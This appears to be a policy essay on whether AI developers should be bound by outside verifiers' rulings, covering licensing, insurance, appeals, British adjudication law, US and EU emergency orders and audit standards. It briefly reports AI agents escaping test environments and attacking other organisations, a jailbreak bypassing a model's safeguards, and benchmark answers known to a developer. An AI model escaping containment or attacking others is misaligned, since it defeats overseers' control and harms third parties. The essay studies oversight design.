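According to AI Frontiers, the key flaw in the American proposals for IVOs is that verifiers have a financial reason to be lenient if developers select and pay them. The Gujarat trial and the studies of credit ratings suggest that this worry is justified.

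The FRONTIER Act tries to deal with it through licensing. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and the Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest and funding sources. But the bill does not define independence for an organization whose clients are AI companies. It explicitly bans financial ties and fees that depend on the result for the annual auditors. For IVOs, which make the harder judgment, it leaves such matters to the Under Secretary's rules. Nothing in section 5 would stop Ashdown from replacing its IVO after a bad report.

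Fathom's case for the bill is that IVOs would compete on a reputation for accuracy, because the government could revoke an IVO's licence if its work did not hold up in practice. The bill requires revocation if, for example, an IVO's plan is seriously misleading, its methods become obsolete, it loses its independence, or the models it verified turn out to have unacceptable safeguards.

An IVO can defend itself against that last charge and keep its licence by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and that the failure happened because the developer ignored the advice. This provision is clever because it makes an honest adverse report the safest thing for the IVO to write. An IVO that was lenient with Ashdown would risk its right to work for anyone. However, the defence could also encourage IVOs to recommend every correction they can think of, and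 developers may take a long defensive list less seriously than a short one.

The threat depends on the government finding out. Gujarat's auditors faced a similar threat, but false reports were still common. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO might operate for years before one exposed it. The bill lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to check whether an IVO's findings can be reproduced, much like the re-checks in the Gujarat trial, but does not require any. An Under Secretary who relied on reports alone would have little basis for revoking a licence.

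Revocation would also be difficult if there were few IVOs. If only two could assess the largest developers, closing one would leave the other with no competition and perhaps too much work. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

Lawsuits would add little pressure. The FRONTIER Act would make licensed IVOs immune from claims over catastrophic harm by the models they assess, except where deliberate misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. A victim would need clear and convincing evidence of that misconduct. Without immunity, one claim could bankrupt a small testing organization, and many might refuse the work. But if an IVO carelessly approved a model that went on to kill thousands of people, the victims could not recover anything from the IVO.

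### Insurance as an alternative

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance. Ashdown would still choose and pay its insurer, but an insurer that underestimated the danger would have to pay for the damage with its own capital. If the law forbade developers to operate without cover, an insurer could demand better monitors before covering a launch, and Ashdown could not launch if every insurer refused.

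Insurers would not bear the whole loss, though. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $500 million, but the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million. A $20 million safeguard that removed the risk would save the public far more than it cost, but the insurer would lose less on average without it. A higher policy limit would reduce the problem, if any insurer could afford to offer one.

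Competition could cause trouble here too. Insurers have little experience of AI catastrophes to base their prices on, so their estimates of the risk would vary widely. Ashdown would take the cheapest offer, which might come from the insurer that had most underestimated the risk. That insurer would eventually lose money for its mistake, but perhaps only after a catastrophe.

Insurance also depends on victims being able to sue. A liability shield like the one in SB 813 would reduce the claims insurers had to pay, which would give them less reason to demand good safeguards. A legislature that wanted insurers to police developers would have to leave developers liable for the harm they cause.

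An insurer would still need someone to test the model, and it could hire an IVO. The IVO's client would then be the insurer, which would lose money if the assessment was too lenient, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the client is the developer that wants to launch. The government could keep the power to revoke the IVO's licence and order re-checks, which would matter most for damage above the policy limit.

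## Can a developer appeal, and must it comply in the meantime?

Under most of the bills on outside verifiers, a developer could disregard an adverse finding, so it would have little need to appeal. A developer bound by a decision needs to know who can change it and whether it must comply while it appeals. If Ashdown's umpire blocks a launch two weeks away and a court takes nine months to decide an appeal, whether Ashdown can launch in the meantime may matter more to it than the court's judgment.

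### Four ways to review a decision

The quickest remedy is to ask the umpire to correct an accidental slip. CMS Law-Now's *Bloor Construction (UK) Ltd v Bowmer & Kirkland (London) Ltd* (2000) describes a building dispute in which an English judge held that a court cannot make the correction itself if the umpire refuses. Building Law Monthly's *Adjudicator Entitled to Correct Obvious Slip* says the error must be obvious and the correction quick, because a wider power would give the losing side another way to attack the decision. A correction should take days and barely affects finality, since the umpire's judgment stays the same.

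A second panel of experts could test the model again and replace the first ruling. This would probably take about as long as the first assessment. However, the panel would be better than a court at spotting a badly designed test. The first ruling would become final only after the deadline for requesting a second panel had passed.

If only the developer can request a second panel, it gets two chances to pass. Suppose each panel has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe model, and the panels' mistakes are independent. A developer that requests a second panel whenever the first refuses has a 36% chance of getting an unsafe model cleared.

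A court that reviews only legality asks whether the decision-maker had the power to decide and followed the rules. Macfarlanes' *A false start* points out that the London Stadium challenge was a limited review of this kind, not an appeal. English law lets parties appeal an arbitration award on points of law, but gives no equivalent right to appeal an expert's decision. Legality review leaves the decision final on the merits, but it can be slow; the stadium case took three years.

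In a full rehearing, a court or tribunal hears the evidence and decides the question again from the start. This offers the best chance of correcting a wrong decision, but it can take years in a complicated technical dispute. The first decision is not final, but it can still be useful if everyone must obey it until the rehearing ends, as in British construction law.

### Construction adjudication in Britain

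A builder whose client refuses to pay may run out of money long before a court decides the case. Parliament responded in 1996 with adjudication, a fast procedure for construction disputes. Under Section 108 of the *Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996*, either party to a construction contract can start it at any time. The contract must set a timetable for appointing an adjudicator and referring the dispute within seven days. The adjudicator then has 28 days to decide, or up to 42 if the referring party agrees. A longer extension needs both sides' consent.

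The adjudicator's decision is binding in the interim, so both sides must obey it at once. Either side can later ask a court, or an arbitrator if the contract allows, to decide the whole dispute again. They can also agree to treat the adjudicator's decision as final.

The first court case on the Act concerned a shopping development in Wales. In January 1999 an adjudicator ordered a contractor, Morrison, to pay its subcontractor Macob about £302,000 plus tax immediately. Morrison refused, saying the adjudicator had decided two points without hearing from the company. It argued that an invalid decision was not a "decision" under the Act, so it did not have to pay unless an arbitrator upheld the decision. Under the contract, arbitration normally could not begin until the building work was complete.

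In *Macob Civil Engineering Ltd v. Morrison Construction Ltd* (1999), Mr Justice Dyson of the England and Wales High Court held that the adjudicator's decision was binding even while Morrison challenged its validity. Otherwise, he reasoned, any loser could delay payment just by alleging unfairness. He acknowledged that many people would think the timetable too tight and likely to cause injustice, but Parliament had chosen speed and left the courts free to decide the dispute properly later.

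Dyson compared the decision to a planning notice requiring an owner to deal with unauthorised building work. An owner who ignores a formally valid notice commits an offence, even if they believe the authority acted in bad faith, unless the notice has already been set aside.

The following year, the Court of Appeal enforced a decision that was admittedly wrong. Bouygues, the main contractor on a building project, had dismissed its subcontractor Dahl-Jensen, and each claimed money from the other. Bouygues was entitled to hold back 5% of the price until later. The adjudicator valued the work and damages at about £6.98 million, subtracted the £6.77 million Bouygues had already paid, and ordered it to pay the difference, but he failed to deduct the 5%.

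*Building* magazine reports that an adjudicator ordered Bouygues to pay Dahl-Jensen £207,741, when Dahl-Jensen should have paid Bouygues £141,254. The mistake cost Bouygues almost £349,000. In *Bouygues (UK) Ltd v Dahl-Jensen (UK) Ltd* (2000), the Court of Appeal applied the same rule as for an expert valuer, that a wrong answer to the right question is binding.

The court upheld the order for Bouygues to pay but suspended its execution because Dahl-Jensen was in liquidation, as the Court of Appeal's *Bresco Electrical Services Ltd v Michael J Lonsdale (Electrical) Ltd* (2019) recounts. Dahl-Jensen's creditors would have shared any payment, and Bouygues might have recovered only a fraction of it later. Requiring a party to pay before the dispute is finally resolved is fair only if that party can expect to get its money back if it wins.

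### When courts refuse to enforce a decision

A court will not enforce an adjudicator's decision if the adjudicator exceeded the jurisdiction the parties gave by deciding a question that nobody referred, or if the procedure was plainly unfair. vLex's *Gosvenor London Ltd v Aygun Aluminium UK Ltd* quotes a 2005 Court of Appeal judgment that states both exceptions. This later rule gives losers somewhat more protection than Dyson's 1999 suggestion that even a procedural error serious enough to invalidate a decision might not excuse the loser from obeying it.

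If Ashdown's umpire worked under these rules, Ashdown could resist a ruling because it rested on a secret test report that Ashdown never had a chance to answer, but not because the umpire had misread the results. Building quotes a judge who in 2011 called it "firmly established" that an error of law or fact is no defence.

The exceptions seldom succeed. *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom* (Nazzini and Godhe, 2024) covers 219 published judgments on enforcement since October 2011. The specialist court enforced 77% of the decisions in full. It refused to enforce all or part of 32 decisions for lack of jurisdiction and 20 for unfair procedure, with ten counted in both groups. Most losing parties never get as far as a judgment. The bodies that nominate adjudicators reported 2,264 new cases in the year to April 2024 alone.

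Nazzini and Godhe also surveyed 166 people who work in adjudication. Only 16% of those who answered said cases typically finished within 28 days, while 48% said they took 29 to 42 days. Just over half had seen no adjudicated dispute go on to court or arbitration in the previous year. Many losing parties may have accepted that the adjudicator was right, but others may have found further proceedings too expensive.

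### Ashdown's launch under two rules

Suppose Ashdown's umpire rules the safeguards inadequate on 1 June, two weeks before the launch. Ashdown files an appeal on 5 June and, after a full rehearing, a court decides it on 1 March the next year.

| Date | If the ruling binds during the appeal | If the appeal suspends the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Ashdown must hold the model back | Ashdown must hold the model back |
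| 5 June | The block continues | The block lifts |
| 15 June | No launch | Ashdown launches with the disputed safeguards |
| 15 July | Ashdown can launch if it has improved the safeguards and the umpire has passed them | The model has been on sale for a month |
| 1 March, if Ashdown wins | It can launch with the original safeguards | It continues selling the model |
| 1 March, if Ashdown loses | The block continues for the original safeguards | It must withdraw the model after eight and a half months on sale |

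If an appeal suspends the ruling, Ashdown should appeal even if it expects to lose, because filing gives it another eight and a half months of sales. Dyson refused to give Morrison a similar advantage. If the ruling stays in force during the appeal, Ashdown will probably do better to improve the safeguards and ask for a new test. But an umpire's mistake could then push Ashdown into expensive changes that don't improve safety.

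Having to comply during an appeal is also harder on Ashdown than on a building contractor. A contractor that wins later can recover its payment, but Ashdown couldn't recover lost sales unless the contract or the law allowed it. A small developer might go out of business before its appeal succeeded. A court could reduce the damage by hearing launch cases first, or by letting the developer release the model to a few customers under close supervision until the appeal is decided.

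### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill that would license IVOs, would make some government orders binding before any court had reviewed them. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An order would take effect when the developer received it and would normally cover modified versions of the model. A developer that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million a day for each violation, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

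The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary view of the risk. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger left no time for them. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the Secretary could not issue another over the same conduct unless the facts were materially different.

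Suppose Ashdown received a provisional order on 1 June. It would have until 11 June to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to give Ashdown the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. That burden of proof would help Ashdown, but the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chose, would run the hearing. The Secretary would have a structural conflict of interest, having issued the order and then deciding the objection to it.

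The provisional order would expire by 16 July unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order, which requires a written finding that the risk exists. A final order issued on 15 July would last 90 days, until 13 October. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but would have to make a new finding based on current facts each time.

Ashdown could not ask a court to review the provisional order until there was a final order, unless it claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. By then, its launch date would be a month past. If the provisional order expired without a final order, it seems no court would ever rule on whether the Secretary had applied the law correctly.

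After a final order, Ashdown could sue in the federal district court in Washington. The judge would have to set a timetable within ten days and would review only whether the order was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Suing would not suspend the order. The bill also appears to prevent the judge from suspending a final order, even temporarily, without first finding it unlawful. Usually, American judges can suspend an order temporarily if the challenger is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm.

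Ashdown could not ignore a final order and then argue, when the government sued for penalties, that the order had been invalid all along. The owner in Dyson's planning example was in the same position. Fixing the model would be a faster way to get an order lifted. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it.

Section 8 would also make this procedure the only way a federal official could restrict an advanced model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

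### Orders and appeals in the EU

The European Commission can already require a developer to reduce a model's risks or restrict its sale in the EU. Article 94 of the AI Act gives the developer procedural rights borrowed from EU product law. The Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before acting, but in an emergency it can act first and hear the developer afterwards. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and let it reply.

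A developer normally has about two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision. The decision stays in force during the challenge unless the judges suspend it, which they can do in urgent cases. The court reviews the decision's legality but has more freedom over fines, which it can cancel, reduce or increase. Either side can appeal the ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law.

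The word "request" in Article 93 could cause an early dispute over whether a developer can appeal, because the EU courts review only acts that have binding legal effects. A request would probably meet that test, since a developer can be fined for refusing it.

Appeals against decisions by notified bodies, which certify some high-risk AI systems, follow a separate procedure. The AI Act requires an appeal procedure to be available but doesn't specify who hears the appeal, how long it may take or whether a suspended certificate stays suspended in the meantime. A company that has never had a required certificate cannot sell the system while it appeals. It could apply to another notified body, but the first must tell the others if it refused a certificate.

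By early December 2026 the Commission had not publicly used its powers to restrict a model or require changes to it. It had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents escaped test environments and attacked other organisations. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission sent each company two requests for information, received their replies on 24 November and had imposed no penalty.

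Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers were also unused, because the bill had not become law.

The first court case may be about whether the AI Act applied to these models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. A company that challenged an order on this point would argue that the Commission had exceeded its jurisdiction, which would be a stronger objection than disputing the Commission's view of the danger.

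### Who can challenge a finding that a model is safe?

Neither Ashdown nor its cloud partner has much reason to contest a finding that clears the model, so any challenge would probably have to come from someone else who has a reason to object and the power to reopen the finding.

State attorneys general would have a limited role under the FRONTIER Act. They could sign up to receive IVOs' reports and ask the Under Secretary to review passages the developer had blacked out. They could also sue a developer that broke the reporting rules or misled the government, although a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put theirs on hold. But the bill would not let them ask a court to replace an IVO's favourable finding just because they disagreed with it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have a firmer basis for acting against OpenAI, through its nonprofit's duties.

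The Under Secretary would be better placed to act, because that official could order another assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident. A favourable finding would therefore have little finality against the government, which is sensible because a danger may become clear only after people start using a model. However, the Under Secretary might do nothing, and outsiders would struggle to force the Secretary to issue an emergency order. American courts generally presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

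In the EU, a panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. Companies that build products on a model can also complain to the Office if they think its developer has broken the rules. An alert or complaint can start an investigation, but it does not stop sales.

Members of the public have even less influence. The FRONTIER Act would let anyone report a critical safety incident confidentially, but it would require the Under Secretary to review only developers' reports. A person who feared a future attack probably could not sue in federal court, which generally requires an actual or imminent injury. Someone already injured could sue the developer under other laws, but the lawsuit would come too late to prevent the harm.

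Employees may be the only people who know that a favourable finding rests on bad evidence. Suppose Ashdown showed the umpire excellent results from a monitor that it had left out of the version it planned to release. An engineer who noticed could alert the umpire or a regulator, but might lose their job for it.

The FRONTIER Act has no section protecting whistleblowers. The broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 included such protections, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Saxena reports that they later split that draft into separate bills, so Congress could still pass the protections in another bill.

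California's SB 53 already bans retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team might have to rely on more general employment law. Even a protected engineer could only supply evidence. Ashdown's contract would have to let the umpire reopen a clearance when new evidence arrived, including evidence from someone outside the contract.

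## Which decisions about AI systems should bind the developer?

Whether Ashdown should have to obey its umpire depends partly on what the umpire has to decide. A binding decision works best when the standard is precise, people outside the company have the expertise to apply it, and they can finish before the launch. Another factor is that mistakenly delaying a launch is easier to put right than mistakenly releasing a system.

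| Question | Example | Precision of the standard | Outside expertise | Suggested effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured fact | How often did testers get past the model's refusals? | High | Several testing groups | Final, unless a re-test shows an error |
| Written threshold | Was that rate above the agreed limit of 1%? | High, if someone can measure it before release | Several testing groups | A stop binds at once |
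| Adequacy of safeguards | Are the safeguards good enough? | Low | Scarce | A stop binds for a limited time |
| Benefits against risks | Is the model worth its dangers? | Very low | No single profession | Advice to a public authority, which decides |

### Measured facts and written thresholds

Suppose Ashdown's umpire tries 10,000 times to make the model help with a cyberattack and succeeds 200 times. Another team with the same access can repeat the test, and people can accept the result without taking a view on whether 2% is too high. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, want most audits to stop at findings like this. They argue that an auditor can establish whether a company trained its model on copyrighted material, but lawmakers must decide whether to allow it. Similarly, a financial auditor may find that a company owes more than it owns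 and may be insolvent, but that finding does not mean the company has failed the audit.

A measurement can still mislead if the developer knows the test. OpenAI had access to the questions and many of the answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that a new standards body should eventually write tests that developers have not seen. He runs Google DeepMind, which would have to take those tests.

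A written threshold sets in advance what happens when a measurement reaches a certain level. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the rule that halts a stock exchange when prices move too far, so that officials don't have to decide during a panic. For AI, the paper proposes an outside supervisor who could stop any action on a short, published list. The list might include starting a training run above a certain size or letting agents work outside a sealed test environment.

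A bill that Anthropic drafted sets a numerical threshold for blocking a model, but in practice the threshold is nearly as vague as the word "adequate". Under the bill, the US government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, or of causing $1 billion in damage. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, independent evaluators would assess the danger, but only federal judges in Washington could halt the model. Evaluators would have to forecast casualties before a release, and two of them could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether an attack would kill 20 people or 200.

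A precise limit has its own drawback, because companies tend to aim for it. If Ashdown may release a model when 1% of attacks on it succeed, the company has little reason to spend money on reducing that rate from 0.9% to 0.1%.

### Adequate safeguards

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for all customers. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that other models carried the same risk. Both claims could have been true, and more testing alone could not have settled the dispute because the two sides had no agreed rule on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall.

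Expertise is also scarce. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports a lack of robust tools, metrics, standards and skills for auditing AI. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most of the researchers who can evaluate the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. An oversight body can notice that a monitor missed an attack without matching the developer's expertise, but it needs enough expertise to judge whether the miss matters.

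These weaknesses are reasons to limit the ruling rather than make it advisory. A finding of inadequate safeguards could block one version of a model for, say, 60 days and list the faults behind the finding. The developer could then fix them and return for a new test, or use the time to challenge the finding.

The umpire also needs enough time. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an outside team took to review it, with the scope of the review set by that team beforehand. A widening gap between the two would be a sign that checking was falling behind, although a long review can still be a bad one. The launch should wait for the review. If the model were cleared automatically at a deadline, Ashdown would benefit from handing it over late, so the time limit should start only when the umpire has everything it needs.

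### Benefits against risks

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, wants companies to submit evidence of a model's expected benefits and possible harms to an international authority before they release it. Libnanews' *AI* reports that he based the idea on drug regulation. But a drug regulator mostly compares benefits and harms to the same patients. An AI model might help millions of office workers while exposing other people to a biological attack, and no laboratory test can establish how much benefit would justify that risk.

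In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs. He would let the government block a model only for unacceptable risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Someone must still decide which risks are unacceptable, but the regulator doesn't have to estimate the value of everything the model might do.

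*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about military and surveillance uses of AI research, proposes giving people from the communities under surveillance the same voting power as technical experts. The paper is right that technical skill gives nobody special authority over whose safety to risk. But a launch may affect most of the world, and no committee could represent everyone. A technical umpire should therefore estimate the risks and let a legislature, or an agency that answers to one, weigh them. The FRONTIER Act would instead have private verifiers weigh the risks.

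### Audit standards boards

An umpire can judge more reliably whether safeguards are adequate if there are already specific tests for adequacy. Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board to do this kind of work, with developers, auditors, regulators and members of the public taking part. The board would keep revising its standards. The model is American accounting, where the Financial Accounting Standards Board issues guidance when new kinds of transaction appear.

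The board's standards would cover the finished model, how the company trains and monitors its models, how the company is run, and whether its staff take safety seriously. An auditor would report a serious fault even if the developer fixed it during the audit. Otherwise a company could submit unsafe models, let the auditor find the problems, and finish with a clean report. Confidentiality agreements between auditors and developers would be public, so readers would know what an auditor could not disclose.

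The proposal is less clear about whether the board's standards would bind anyone. Manheim and colleagues argue that audits should provide information and leave requirements to regulators, but also want standards groups to set tests that a model must pass before its development or release can continue. The two positions are compatible only if these jobs are separate. The board would write the test, an umpire would apply it to a particular model, and a law or contract would forbid release without a pass, because the board could not otherwise stop a launch.

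Hassabis suggests updating tests about every three months at first, so the pass mark could change while Ashdown's model was under review. The simplest rule would be to apply the version of the tests in force when Ashdown submitted the model, with an exception for a serious danger that nobody knew about at the time.

Manheim and colleagues admit that a board would not solve regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its overseers. They also leave open how to fund the board and who would run it.

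### Why a developer might agree to be bound

Ashdown's directors might intend to follow their umpire's advice next year but expect to ignore it when a competitor is about to launch. A binding agreement lets them commit to following it while they are under less pressure. Hassabis describes the industry as locked in an intense commercial and geopolitical race, and several of its leaders said in September 2026 that they could not slow down alone.

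Sahoo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple model. Each organisation chooses a level of restraint, *r*, between 0 and 1, while its competitors' average restraint is *R*. With the paper's default numbers, the organisation's payoff is:

0.8(1 − *r*)*R* + 0.3*r* − 0.6*r*²

The first term is the advantage an organisation gets from holding back less while others hold back, the second is the benefit to its reputation, and the third is what it loses through restraint. Each organisation does best where 0.3 − 0.8*R* − 1.2*r* = 0. If they all reason this way, they all settle at 0.15. Each would be better off if everyone chose about 0.39, but any one of them could then gain by dropping to zero. A binding rule could hold them all at 0.39, and they would benefit as long as the expense of running it was less than the gain. The numbers are invented and the model assumes that a veto works,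 so it explains why companies might want to be bound but doesn't show that binding would succeed.

It also suggests that binding one company is not enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a single developer first publish who can stop what, with binding limits to come later through a contract or law, because a limit on one company alone would put it at a disadvantage. Even a national law might not cover every competitor. Hassabis wants his rules to cover advanced models from every country, but TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* notes that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit theirs.

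A binding ruling also ends the dispute, whereas executives who dislike advice can order another test, ask a different adviser or raise the matter again a week later. Before a rocket launch, each control station reports in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the launch without that station having to persuade the others. Developers may take an oversight body's warnings more seriously if they know it can issue a binding order, even if it rarely does.

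### An invented calculation

The numbers in this example are invented, and the units for harm and cost could be millions of dollars. A model has a 2% chance of being unsafe. Releasing an unsafe model causes harm of 500, and delaying any model costs its developer 20. The umpire stops 80% of unsafe models, but also 10% of safe ones.

Out of 1,000 models:

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
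| Stopped | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Cleared | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

After the umpire orders a stop, the chance that the model is unsafe is 16 in 114, or about 14%. The expected harm from releasing it is 14% of 500, or about 70, much more than the loss of 20 from a delay. But suppose the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm and other people would bear the rest. It would then expect to lose 7 by launching and 20 by waiting, so it would override the umpire if it could.

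If the developer must obey the umpire's order to stop a release, the umpire prevents 16 harmful releases per 1,000 models reviewed, which avoids a loss of 8,000 units. The 114 delays cause a loss of 2,280 units. The net gain is 5,720 units, or about 5.7 per model.

Binding decisions can be worthwhile even if the umpire is often wrong. In this example, six out of every seven models it stops are safe, but the stops still prevent more harm than the delays cause. The two become equal at 400 stops per 1,000 models, when the umpire stops 16 unsafe models and 384 safe ones, or about 39% of all safe models. Above that rate of false alarms, binding does more harm than good.

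Liability could achieve the same result without a binding ruling. A developer liable for at least 29% of the harm would expect to lose more than 20 by launching, so it would obey the umpire voluntarily. However, a developer cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

The calculation assumes that a delay always makes an unsafe model safe, but the developer might fail to fix it or a competitor might release something just as dangerous. It counts the cost of delay to the developer but not to users who would have benefited from the model. If the full cost of a delay were above about 70, binding would not be worthwhile even with the original error rates. The calculation also omits the umpire's fees and the reputational damage from overriding the umpire.

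Making decisions binding might also change how people behave. An oversight body might hesitate to stop a model if its decisions were binding. A developer might build better safeguards to avoid having its model stopped, or it might hide more of the evidence.

The umpire's success rate would be the hardest number to estimate. If 2% of models are unsafe and developers release ten a year, an unsafe one appears about once every five years, and it would take decades to learn whether the umpire catches 80% of them. Someone could test the umpire sooner by secretly submitting models with deliberately weakened safeguards, although real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones.

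### Objections to binding rulings

A developer can ignore mistaken advice but has to follow a mistaken binding ruling. This is a particular danger in AI because tests become outdated so quickly. Manheim and colleagues think that a standard suited to ChatGPT at its release would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023. The best response is to make errors easier to catch and to limit how long they last. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. A ruling can also expire or, as in British construction law, bind only until a court reconsiders it. Some wrong rulings would still prevent a launch, but the calculation suggests that this can be acceptable.

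Another objection is that nobody elected the oversight body. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing models and certify outside auditors, without government oversight. Its enforcement powers are still undefined (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies modeled it on FINRA, an industry-funded body that regulates American brokerage firms. But FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulators and oversee them, according to Fortune (2026).

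A public authority should oversee any body with binding power over AI launches. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have each developer name the person who can stop a model and disclose whether anyone has ever used or tested that power. The overseer must also be willing to use its powers. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

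Binding power also gives a developer more reason to capture the umpire. The developer could negotiate a list of triggers so narrow that none would ever apply, or keep the right to end the contract of an umpire it disliked. Independent appointment and payment reduce this risk but do not remove it. But making the umpire advisory would not protect the decision from the developer's influence, because the developer would then make the decision itself.

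Capture could also lead to unjustified stops. The concerns that prompted the June order against Anthropic reportedly came from the chief executive of Amazon. Whatever his motives were, a competitor or a hostile official could misuse the power to order stops. Amodei wants any power to block models to come with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. An umpire should therefore have to give the developer its evidence and reasons when it orders a stop.

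Boards often limit their own future choices, though directors may object that a promise to obey somebody else keeps them from using their own judgment, as the law expects them to. A company that borrows money may promise the bank not to sell its main factory without permission, and the directors use their judgment when they decide whether the loan is worth it. Ashdown's board could defend a three-year agreement on cyber safeguards in the same way, but it would have more trouble defending a permanent promise to let an outsider decide every launch. If a statute makes the ruling binding, the objection mostly disappears, because directors have no discretion to break the law.

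### One-way finality

A stop and a clearance need not be equally binding. Under one-way finality, the developer must obey a stop, but a clearance does not bind the developer, regulators or courts. If the umpire cleared Ashdown's model, the directors could still hold it back, a regulator could block it, and a hospital that suffered an attack could sue.

In the invented calculation, 4 of the 886 cleared models are unsafe, or about one in 220. That is low enough to justify a launch, because a delay that causes a loss of 20 is worthwhile only if the chance of a harm of 500 is above 4%. But new evidence could easily raise the chance to 5%, and if the clearance were final, the model could not be stopped even though stopping it had become worthwhile. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model or people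 find new uses for it. They want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

One-way finality also limits the damage a captured umpire can do. A lenient clearance would be worth less to a developer because it would not protect the developer from regulators or from claims by people it injured.

A developer that passed would gain the umpire's clearance to launch, and the agreement could stop the umpire from withdrawing it without new evidence. As in Connecticut, the developer could also show a court the clearance as evidence that it took care, but it would not get immunity.

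The case for one-way finality depends on a wrong stop doing less harm than a wrong release. This is usually true before a launch, but less often once people rely on a model. When the US government cut off foreign access to Mythos 5, many allied governments were already using Mythos to find security weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security. A stop on a model in use should therefore be reviewed sooner than one on an unreleased model, and the umpire should be able to exempt users who need the model for defence.
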